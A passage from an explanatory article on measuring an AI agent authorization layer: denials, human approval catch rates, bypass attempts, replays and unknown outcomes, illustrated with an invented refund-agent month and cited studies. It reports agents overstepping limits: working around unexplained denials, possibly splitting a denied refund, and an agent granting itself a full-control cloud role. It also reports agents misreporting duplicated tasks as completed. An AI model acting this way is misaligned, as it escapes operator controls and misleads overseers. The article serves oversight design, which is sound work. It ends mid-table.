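| Airline, any denial | 33 | 38.6% → 69.7% | 6.1% → 51.5% |
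| Airline, no denial | 117 | 84.8% → 84.8% | 72.6% → 71.8% |
| Retail, any denial | 72 | 74.0% → 82.3% | 48.6% → 66.7% |
| Retail, no denial | 270 | 89.5% → 88.8% | 78.1% → 76.7% |

Denials seem to have helped on the airline tasks where they occurred. With the layer, those tasks succeeded less often than tasks without denials, 69.7% against 84.8%, but agents did far worse on the same tasks without the layer. Denials occur on the tasks where agents tend to break the rules. An operator who looked only at the trials with the layer could miss this and blame the denials for the lower success rate.

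The size of the gain is less certain. The airline group has only 33 pairs, few enough for chance to matter. GPT-5.2's share of airline tasks with four successes rose by 12.9 points even in the group where the layer never refused anything. The benchmark also bases success largely on the final state of the database, so blocking a wrong cancellation can by itself turn a failure into a success, though a customer who wanted the cancellation might not consider it one.

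Recovery also depends on whether the policy leaves an allowed way to finish. Using a different benchmark, which covers prompt injection, Palumbo and colleagues tested a strict policy that blocks most consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content. In runs without an attack, agents finished only 10 of 287 tasks after a refusal. Under a policy that checked where each argument came from, they finished 36 of 151.

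Explaining a refusal also helps agents recover. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built CapLease, a layer that limits how often an agent can use one authorization, and tested recovery on 100 tasks under attack. Agents safely completed 9 tasks without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan. The explanations didn't appear to weaken the layer. In a smaller set of 35 tasks, no version of the feedback led to an unsafe effect, and all 97 benign cases succeeded.

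Sankar and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and giving it a hint raised the share of denied actions that later went through properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. The recovery figures aren't directly comparable with those for CapLease, which count tasks. These count denied actions, many of which should never go through. An operator should therefore measure recovery separately for each denial reason, because a high rate is good for malformed calls but alarming for forbidden ones.

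Agents may look for a workaround when a denial comes without an explanation. In Davidovich and colleagues' study, agents saw restrictions only as ordinary errors, such as a refused connection. They hardly ever gave up. With the restrictions in place, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. On two tasks that the researchers studied closely, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled. Almost all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't download it.

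For a coding agent, that may be acceptable. But a refund agent that is denied a $500 payment might pay $250 twice, and each payment could pass the policy. The denial count would include the refusal but not the two payments. To find such cases, an operator can list every call that moved money or issued credit later in the same conversation as a denied refund.

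## How can one tell whether human approval works or is being bypassed?

In the invented month, the layer sent 6,000 refunds to managers, who answered 5,900 of them and approved 5,700. The *approval rate* is the share of answered requests that people approve:

approval rate = approved ÷ (approved + rejected) = 5,700 ÷ 5,900 = 96.6%

Real products have similar figures. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%. The rise could mean that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands, or that people read less of what they approve.

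The approval rate can't separate those two explanations. Suppose 200 of the 5,900 invented requests deserved refusal. Managers who read every request carefully would reject exactly those 200. Managers who rejected 200 at random would have the same approval rate, but they would stop only about 7 bad refunds and turn away about 193 customers who were owed money.

The rate also depends on what people are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out its steps before starting. That suggests people do reject more when they have something substantial to judge. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users caught something dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looked at 15 production systems that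 pause for approval and found that most ask about each command or call individually.

Approvers' own accounts of how careful they are aren't enough to show whether human approval works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of those who answered, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Careful code review is also a poor guide to careful approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most of their agents' code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving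 agents, and 43% among those who didn't.

### Catch rate on planted requests

A more direct test is to plant requests that the approver ought to refuse and count how many get refused:

catch rate = planted requests refused ÷ planted requests answered

A manager who refuses every request would have a 100% catch rate, so the catch rate needs to be reported alongside the share of legitimate requests that the same people approve.

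Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them forbidden, and showed each person one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
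| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last improvement, from the log to the rearranged version, could be due to chance. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly with each screen, which the catch rate does not measure.

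Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file. A test made up only of obviously wrong requests would miss this kind of failure. For the refund agent, one planted request could be a $60 refund on a lamp that the shop has already replaced, with the replacement shown only in the order history.

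The planted request must also break a rule that the approver knows. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. In one group of 34, every action needed the participant's approval. This group allowed 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of the extra ones. Approval of the extra actions ranged from 21% for announcing the user's trip in public to 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome the phone call, so approving it isn't clear evidence of inattention.

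Even attentive people may disagree about risk. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 safe and the cautious one 45. Real managers may disagree less, but a planted request whose risk is disputed would still measure their temperament more than their attention.

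In a live product, a planted refund must have no route to the payment company, so approving it moves no money. The log should mark it as a test, and the month's totals should exclude it. It seems fair to tell managers that tests happen without telling them when.

The sample will usually be small. If managers in the invented month had refused 21 of 60 planted requests, the catch rate would be 35%, and the true rate would probably lie between 24% and 48%. That range is narrow enough to show that the managers miss many planted requests, but too wide to show whether they improved by five points since the month before.

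### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic published a much larger test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

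The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also put the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each call instead of a person, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic gives the two totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
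| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A product that required approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% figure is rough because it rests on six cases, but it's a reason to doubt that a person makes a good backup for an automated check.

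The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

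An operator can make the same comparison by recording how many requests the approver had already answered that day when each planted request arrived. If the catch rate falls steeply as that number rises, sending the approver more requests may make review worse. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. When the system sent the reviewer 64% of all actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent every action. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to data from real reviewers of agent actions.

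Two other studies found higher refusal rates than Anthropic's 13.6%. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of forbidden requests with the plainest screen, and participants in Yan's study who had to review every action refused about 60% of the extra ones. Forbidden requests made up half of Hossain's test and more than a third of Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. People probably look harder when bad requests are common. Such requests are rare in most real queues, so Anthropic's design is more realistic in that respect. The three studies also differ in their participants, screens and tasks, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

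The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, which may have made them careless. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic gives the 89% without a count of the harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the study. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, a week before making auto mode the default on several of its plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

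The shops in the invented month can't use this evidence to judge how well their managers review refund requests, because those requests are easier to read than shell commands and managers lose money if they are wrong. The shops would need to test their managers with planted requests of their own.

### Decision time and expiry

*Decision time* is the time from when the approver opens a request to when they answer it. It excludes time in the queue, which is part of the delay the customer experiences.

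Decision times are informative when they are very short. If the order and the conversation take 30 seconds to read and a manager approves in two, the manager didn't read them. Yan's participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, but the descriptions were only about a sentence long, so they may have had time to read them. A useful report therefore gives the share of approvals that took less than a plausible reading time, split by amount and by approver.

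A longer decision time does not always mean a better review. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the facts arranged around the consequence decided about five seconds faster than those who had to work through the log, and they did not approve more forbidden requests. A decision may also take longer simply because the approver was interrupted.

Many products don't record when a person starts reviewing a request. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes a span for the time a Claude Code tool call spends waiting for a permission decision. That includes any time the user was away from the screen, so a four-minute wait could include only two seconds of review. To measure review time, the approval screen has to log when the person opened the request.

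The *expiry rate* is the share of requests that lapse because nobody answers:

expiry rate = expired requests ÷ requests sent to a person = 100 ÷ 6,000 = 1.7%

These 100 customers got no refund and no decision. If the operator counted them as rejections, rejections would rise from 200 to 300 and the managers would look stricter than they were. A high expiry rate usually points to too few approvers or too short a window. AgentValet's product documentation, *Approve via magic link*, states that the link in the approver's email is valid for 24 hours, but the queued action can expire after ten minutes. An operator who looked only at the link's lifetime would not understand why so many requests were missed.

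Expired approval requests need their own status in the log. In *Job is pending, waiting for approval, then become skipped*, a question on Microsoft's community forum, a user describes a software job that changed from waiting for approval to "skipped" before the approver got to it. The user could find no log for that stage, so they could not tell why the status had changed.

### Sessions and rules that remove the prompt

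Catch rate, decision time and expiry only cover requests that reach a person, and users can arrange not to be asked. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts the share who allow any shell command at 5%. Another 43% have rules for running Python or similar programs, which are nearly as broad because those programs can do almost anything.

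*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

An operator can track two shares here:

- sessions that start without prompts ÷ all sessions
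- actions that ran under a user's standing rule ÷ all actions that would otherwise have needed a person

Suppose a shop using the refund agent raises the threshold for manager approval from $100 to $500. Managers would no longer see most of the refunds they used to check, yet the approval rate, the catch rate and the decision time might all stay the same. The number of requests would drop, and only the second share would rise.

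Both shares depend on recording who or what made each decision. OpenAI's coding agent Codex logs its approval policy once per session, then records for each tool call whether a setting or a user decided, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). Claude Code's logs also distinguish a user's one-off approval from a lasting one. Without such a field, a log could show every call as approved even if no person had reviewed any of them.

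An agent can be under oversight even when users see no approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions users who avoid prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage. Those sessions should be counted separately. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often but interrupt the agent more often.

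Standing rules may also remove fewer prompts than their designers expect. In Yan's study, 35 participants each set four rules to "allow", "ask" or "never" before the simulated day began, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. An operator who watched only the rules would have missed most of these actions.

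Some products offer to turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating these approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. One of their interviewees, describing similar requests that kept appearing, said, "So after that, I stopped caring". A rule learned from such approvals would keep allowing requests that the user had approved without paying attention.

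### Counting approval bypass attempts

A prompt that a user has switched off with permission is a choice the product offers. An *approval bypass attempt* is an event in which a call that still needs a person's approval comes up for release without a valid one. The layer can recognise four kinds:

- **No approval on file.** The policy requires one and the layer has no record of it.
- **Different arguments.** Somebody approved a $60 refund and the call is for $600.
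- **An expired or used approval.** The approval was genuine, but its time or its number of uses has run out.
- **An approver without the right.** The person who approved had no authority over that action.

When the agent first proposes a large refund without an approval on file, that isn't a bypass attempt, because the authorization layer returns "ask a person". The call counts as a bypass attempt only if it then comes up for release still without approval.

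The layer can detect the first three kinds if each approval covers one exact call, as in the UT Austin slides. *Agenra* has similar single-use permits, and a call uses up its permit even if the tool then fails.

Detecting the fourth kind requires information about people. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, gives the example of a support agent who approves a $5,000 refund they couldn't have issued by hand. He recommends checking permissions again at the moment of execution, because someone's role may change while an approval sits in a queue.

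Refused attempts and successful ones need separate counts. For the refund agent they might look like this:

| What was wrong (invented month) | Refused | Ran anyway |
|---|---:|---:|
| No approval on file | 12 | 0 |
| Arguments differed from those approved | 30 | 2 |
| Approval had expired | 18 | 0 |
| Approver lacked the right | 6 | 4 |
| **Total** | **66** | **6** |

The 72 attempts exclude reuse of an approval, which the month's records already count among the 150 replays. All 72 concern refunds that the layer had sent to a manager, and the month's totals count each of those refunds once, by how it ended. The six that ran are among the 5,700 approved refunds, so only 5,694 of those had a valid approval.

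The 66 refusals are in the layer's log. The six successes are harder to find, because the layer released them without detecting a problem. The operator has to compare each of the 5,700 with its approval, checking the arguments, the expiry time, and what the approver was allowed to approve at that moment. Checking the approver's authority requires a history of people's rights. If the company stores only current roles, a manager promoted last week will seem to have had the authority before the promotion.

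Combining the two counts into a success rate would be misleading. The rate would be 8.3% (six out of 72), but if a software fault caused 1,000 more refused attempts, it would fall to 0.6% even though the same six refunds had gone out. The table also can't include the 15 refunds with no decision on file, because they never reached the layer.

### Separating mistakes from intent

Most of these events have innocent explanations, although the word "attempt" suggests intent. An amount may differ because the software rounded it or because the customer added a second lamp after the manager had approved the first. An approval may expire in a slow queue. Under *Agenra*'s rule, the permit for a failed call would already be used when the call is honestly retried. It is therefore better for the layer to log only what it can observe, such as "amount differs from approved amount", and for a reviewer to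 add the cause later: software fault, agent error, human error, deliberate, or unknown.

Mismatches that begin with one software release and are all a cent or less are almost certainly a bug. A change that increases the amount or sends the money to a new recipient deserves more suspicion than one that reduces the amount. So does a call that the agent resubmits in altered form after being told why it was refused. The reviewer should also look for instructions in whatever the agent had read beforehand, because an outsider may have written them to cause the change.

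Holloran points out that the same model writes both a call and its explanation, so the explanation is no more reliable than the agent's final reports. An agent can also go far beyond its instructions with no sign of an attacker. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The automated check stopped it by comparing the role with the request, which didn't require knowing why Claude had chosen that role.

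## How are replays told apart from ordinary retries?

In the invented month, the authorization layer refused 150 refunds as *replays*, because each would have used a permission more times than allowed. But a repeated call may instead be a retry after a timeout or a refund for the customer's second lamp.

It helps to separate the permission from the *token*, a piece of data that the layer issues as proof that a call may run. The permission is what somebody agreed to, such as one $60 refund. If the agent asks again after a timeout, one permission can end up with two tokens. Four events can then look much the same in a log:

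| Event | Example | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The same request, resent with the same idempotency key | The lamp refund times out and the software sends it again | No, as long as the payment company still has the key |
| An old token, presented again | A call arrives with a token that has already paid for the lamp | The layer should refuse it. The cause may be a badly written retry or a stolen token |
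| A fresh token for a permission already used | The agent writes the refund call again and the layer issues a new token | Yes. The agent may ask, but the layer shouldn't issue the token |
| A new permission for a similar action | The customer asks for a refund on her second lamp | Usually not |

Some authorization layers use separate identifiers for retries and replays. *Runtime authorization API*, the documentation for AegisAgent's authorization layer, describes two optional identifiers. If an agent repeats a request ID, the layer returns its original decision, but if the agent repeats a *nonce* (a single-use value), the layer refuses the call with HTTP status code 409.

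Payment services also use 409 for ordinary retries. Jena and colleagues recommend returning it when a retry arrives while the original request is still running, and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to wait and then resend with the same key. An operator who counted every 409 as a replay would include these harmless retries. An operator also can't count retries from AegisAgent's audit log, because the layer writes no second entry for a repeated request ID.

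Request IDs in the Model Context Protocol don't distinguish retries from new actions. Since July 2026, a client that loses its connection during a response must resend the call under a new request ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

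### When it is safe to send a request again

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if the service guarantees that it will carry out requests with the same key at most once, or if there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. A search that finds no refund isn't proof, because the original request may still be running or the search results may be out of date.

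In one experiment, several OpenAI models received a timed-out call, its original key and the service's rules. Some prompts also included a second key that offered no protection. When the prompt labelled this key "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", it reused the right key in only 10 of 40, sent the request with the wrong key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose the right key every time. The tasks were simulated and the models ran with reasoning switched off, so these rates may not apply to a real product. A product can avoid the risk by having ordinary software attach the key, so that the model never chooses one.

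If the original attempt failed, a retry with the wrong key produces only one refund. Liu and colleagues still count the retry as unjustified, because nothing the agent could see ruled out a duplicate. An operator can apply the same standard to its own log by comparing the key on each resend with the key on the first attempt, which finds bad retries even when they did no harm.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services, including cases where a timed-out request took effect after the agent had tried again. None of the 432 resends with the original key produced a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 resends produced one. In two more cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates.

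The key can also change without any decision by the model. Stripe's software libraries can generate keys and retry automatically, but a program that retries through a separate library call or after a restart has to store the key and supply it again.

### Semantic replay and the three bounds

A layer can make every token single-use and still pay twice. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500:

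1. The layer issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds.
2. The acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks to make the transfer again.
3. The layer checks its list of used tokens. The agent isn't presenting an old token, so the layer issues a fresh one.
4. A second $500 goes out.

Each transfer used its own token, but the user had confirmed only one transfer and lost $1,000. Xu and colleagues call this *semantic replay*, which means using one authorization beyond its limit, even if every token is new.

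To detect a replay, the layer has to count uses of the permission. Xu and colleagues identify a permission by the action, the user's confirmation and the number of uses the user agreed to, which they call *b*. The action includes the user, the operation, all of its arguments and the target. The agent's session and the worker that runs the call are also recorded, but changing them doesn't create a new permission, so an agent can't get another $500 by restarting or handing the task to a second agent.

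Their test for a permission good for *b* uses has three parts:

- uses issued ≤ *b*
- uses admitted ≤ *b*
- effects carried out ≤ *b*

In the failed example, *b* is 1 and all three counts are 2. The three counts can also differ. If the layer issues two tokens but the agent uses only one, it has broken the first bound, but no money has gone missing yet. If the layer admits one transfer and the bank carries it out twice, this breaks only the third bound, and checking tokens would not have prevented it.

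CapLease, the layer that Xu and colleagues built, enforces the first two bounds with a permanent record of each permission. Each permitted use moves through three states. For the same $500 transfer, the steps are:

1. **Issued.** The user's confirmation creates a record with one available use. The database allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the call runs, the layer marks the use as prepared and derives an idempotency key from the record, the number of the use and the tool. The change happens in a single indivisible step, so if two workers try at once, only one can succeed.
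3. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the layer marks the use as committed.

If the acknowledgement gets lost, the use stays in the prepared state. When the agent asks again, the layer finds the existing record and resends the transfer with the same key, and the bank returns the original receipt without paying again. All three counts stay at 1. A user's cancellation stops the transfer only if it reaches the record before preparation does.

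### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions and disrupted the outcome each time. Of 10,152 runs, 4,036 (39.8%) included a repeat request equivalent to the first:

| Disruption | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
|---|---:|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

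The overall rates for the three families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behaviour wasn't specific to one model. When the layer tracked only token IDs, it refused every old token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeat requests.

The 39.8% comes from runs that all had a disruption, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary refunds lead to a repeat request. The four types of disruption were also equally common, which they wouldn't be in a real product. Asking again is often sensible, because when an agent gets no acknowledgement, the transfer may not have happened. The experiment shows that repeat requests are routine after a fault, so an authorization layer has to expect them even from agents that nobody has attacked.

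In a second test, Xu and colleagues ran different controls on 282 scripted workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are published systems that check whether an agent has the authority for an action. *SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol in which the user authorizes one operation and a separate custodian performs it, so the agent never holds the password or key involved. Server Ledger is a version of CapLease that keeps the permission's details on the server and gives the worker only a reference to them. The table lists how often each failure got through:

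| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | Fresh token for a used permission | Same token used twice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
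| Authority check + CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are designed to decide whether an action is allowed, not to count how often it happens, so their 100% figures are less serious than they look. The SUDP row is more informative because SUDP has single-use grants tied to an exact operation, and a fresh grant for the same confirmation still got through every time.

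The tie between CapLease and Server Ledger is probably the most useful result for product teams. It suggests that the protection comes from the permanent record, which they can keep in an ordinary database without a new kind of token.

CapLease also worked when permissions allowed 2, 5 or 10 uses, and when the researchers killed and restarted the software on 12,000 different schedules. The agent could still use its full allowance in all 1,128 legitimate configurations, so the layer wasn't refusing everything. But it depends on correct labels, and a mislabeled refund tool could bypass the counting entirely. Across 9,584 security cases, no unsafe action ran when the tools were described accurately. When the researchers marked tools that change something as read-only, 9,302 cases ended in an unsafe action.

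### Recognising the same action in a different form

The layer can count uses only if it recognises a repeated action, but an agent may write the same call differently the second time. One call might give the amount as $60 and the next as 6,000 cents. If the layer treats these as different actions, it will not count the second as a repeat.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects, across 27 high-risk tools. Matching rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that evaded recognition from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 pairs to 3. The rules never merged two actions that had different effects. Avoiding wrong merges matters as much as the evasion rate, because a layer that treated the refunds for the two lamps as one action would refuse the second. With 324 pairs, though, the true rate of wrong merges could still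 be nearly 1%.

A fingerprint of the call's text isn't enough to find repeats. AegisAgent computes one from the tool, action, target and arguments, after putting the fields in a fixed order and removing spaces. Since $60 and 6,000 cents have different fingerprints, a layer that relied on fingerprints would miss a refund repeated with the amount in the other unit. A failed match blocks the refund when the layer is checking for approval, but lets it through when the layer is checking for replays.

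### If the remote service ignores keys

If the service doesn't honour idempotency keys, the layer can still limit how many uses it issues and admits, but it can't limit the effects. When Xu and colleagues connected CapLease to a test service that ignored keys, duplicates appeared after crashes that happened once the service had done the work but before the layer received the receipt. Each time, the layer's record correctly showed one use, still in the prepared state. The layer could then either resend, which might pay twice, or wait, which might leave the customer unpaid.

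One workaround is to check whether the action has already taken effect before retrying it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) do this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, but acknowledge that simultaneous attempts can still produce duplicates within a small window. Their keys may also fail to distinguish retries from new actions, because each key is computed from the agent, the action, its content and a block of time. A retry that falls into the next block would get a new key, and two legitimate refunds with identical content in the same block would share one. Storing a key for each action avoids both problems.

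Some duplicates happen when the agent doesn't retry. Li simulated a network that delivers one request twice. The agent sees a normal success, so it has no reason to check. Even the six strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74% of these episodes. In a test with four models, offering keys on every write cut the rate from 74% to 7%. The authorization layer would have admitted each call once, so nothing in its log would look wrong.

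Client software that retries automatically also causes duplicates. In Li's test, adding automatic retries reduced the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The retries turned each lost acknowledgement into a second effect before the model received any error.

Services that honour keys do so only for a limited time. Stripe's 24-hour minimum applies only to its older interface, and the newer one has a 30-day window. The billing company Chargebee has a window of only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests* guide. A resend after 45 minutes would be harmless at Stripe but could cause a second effect at Chargebee. An operator needs to know a resend's age as well as its key to judge whether it was safe.

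### Replay measures for the invented month

The first measure is the number of replay refusals by type. The operator should also look up whether the original refund was paid, because a refused repeat may come from a customer who is still waiting for her money:

| Type of refusal (invented month) | Refused | Original paid | Original not paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old token presented again | 45 | 43 | 2 |
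| Fresh token requested for a used permission | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Second of two simultaneous requests | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **150** | **138** | **12** |

The layer prevented a second payment in 138 cases. In the other 12, it had allowed a customer's refund that then failed, and it refused the retry. These 12 false denials are in addition to the 710 estimated from the other refusal reasons.

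Resending the request with the original key may not help. On its older interface, Stripe saves the first result once processing has begun, even if it is an error, and returns it for every retry with that key. The operator has to establish that the refund didn't happen before allowing a new attempt with a new key. CapLease's published design has no transition from prepared back to issued, so a product that copied it would need to add one or ask for a new confirmation.

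Two further measures cover repeats that the layer didn't refuse. *Harmless resends* are extra requests that caused no extra effect because the service recognised the key. *Excess admissions* are admissions beyond what a permission allows:

excess admissions = the sum, over all permissions, of any admissions above *b*

A resend under the original admission doesn't count as excess, because it takes no new use of the permission. The invented month's figures, which also account for the 35 duplicate refunds, are:

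| Event (invented month) | Count | Led to a second refund |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resent with the original key | 1,160 | 3 |
| Resent with a changed or missing key | 40 | 22 |
| Excess admission | 14 | 10 |
| **Total second refunds** | | **35** |

The 1,157 harmless resends suggest that the retry code works. The three exceptions arrived after the payment company had deleted the key. Stripe adds the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true" to any response it replays from an earlier request, so the operator can use the header to check the count. The header count will be lower, though, because if the first request never reached Stripe, Stripe processes the resend as a new request and doesn't add the header.

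Who has to fix the 35 duplicate refunds depends on how many refunds the layer admitted. In 25 cases it admitted one and two went out, so the fault is in the code that sends requests or in how long the service keeps keys. In the other 10, the layer itself released the refund twice. The four excess admissions that caused no second refund need the same repair as those 10, since only luck prevented a duplicate. The 18 resends with a wrong key that did no damage also need fixing, since they too were harmless only by luck.

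The last measure is the rate of duplicate effects:

duplicates per thousand writes = 1,000 × 35 ÷ 94,790 = 0.37

This rate depends heavily on how often the network has problems. If all 35 duplicates followed one of the 300 refunds whose outcome was unknown at first, the rate among those refunds would be 117 per thousand. A month with twice as many timeouts could then have twice as many duplicates without any change to the layer or the retry code. Reporting both rates makes it easier to tell a bad month on the network from a new bug.

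The true number of duplicates may also be above 35. The operator found these because both refunds traced back to one action. If the agent rewrote the call and the layer failed to recognise it as a repeat, the second refund would have its own action ID and be among the 94,740 that look finished and accounted for. If the layer missed 13.9% of rewritten repeats, as in Xu and colleagues' test without tool-specific rules, the 90 refusals of fresh tokens would be the 86.1% it caught, and about 15 more repeats would have got through. At a miss rate of 0.9%, about one would have got through. Those rates come from pairs of calls built for a test, so the real number could be quite different.

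The agents' own reports are unlikely to reveal the missing cases. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. A better method is to group the payment company's refunds by order line and look for lines where the total exceeds what the customer paid.

That search also catches a mistake that the three bounds allow. If the agent sends a manager a second request for the same lamp and the manager approves it, the layer has two genuine permissions, each used once. Every count is within its limit, but the customer gets $120 for a $60 lamp.

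## What should be reported when nobody knows whether an action happened?

Suppose the layer admits the $60 lamp refund, the software sends it, and no reply has arrived after 30 seconds. The log now contains a timeout, which fits at least four different events at the payment company:

| What really happened | Result if the agent now sends a new refund |
|---|---|
| The request never ran | The customer gets her $60 |
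| It ran, but the reply got lost | She gets $120 |
| It is still in flight and will run later | She gets $120 once the late request runs |
| It was a batch of ten refunds that stopped after six | Six customers get paid twice if the agent resends the whole batch |

An error message can leave the same doubt. Stripe tells developers to treat a request that returns the server error code 500 as "indeterminate", because the refund may have gone out anyway. A crash in the operator's own software can also leave the outcome unknown. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling a company's agents, lists five points at which a crash can interrupt a call. At the earliest, the log shows that a process had claimed the call but not sent it. This doesn't prove that the call will never be sent, because the process may still be running and could send it later. At the latest, the service has already answered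 and only the operator's record is missing.

Sometimes it is certain that the service didn't perform the action, which Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call a definite failure in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*. They tested how different policies handle failures, using scripts in place of a language model. One policy tried a second supplier after every error. When the first supplier had acted but its reply was lost, the policy finished all 50 runs but caused a duplicate in each. When the first supplier had timed out without acting, the policy finished all 50 runs with no duplicates.

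A more cautious policy stopped after each timeout and recorded the outcome as unknown. It caused no duplicates, but it left the work undone in the 50 runs where a retry would have been safe. The timeout looked the same whether or not a retry was safe, so no rule based on the timeout alone could have handled both cases correctly.

### Counting the 300 unknown refunds

In the invented month, 300 of the 95,700 admitted refunds had an unknown outcome at first. Later evidence showed that 240 had gone out and 40 had not, and 20 are still open. A dashboard that has only "success" and "failure" must put all 300 in one of the two:

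| Treatment of the 300 (invented month) | Done | Not done | Unknown | Refunds in the effect record beyond those counted as done |
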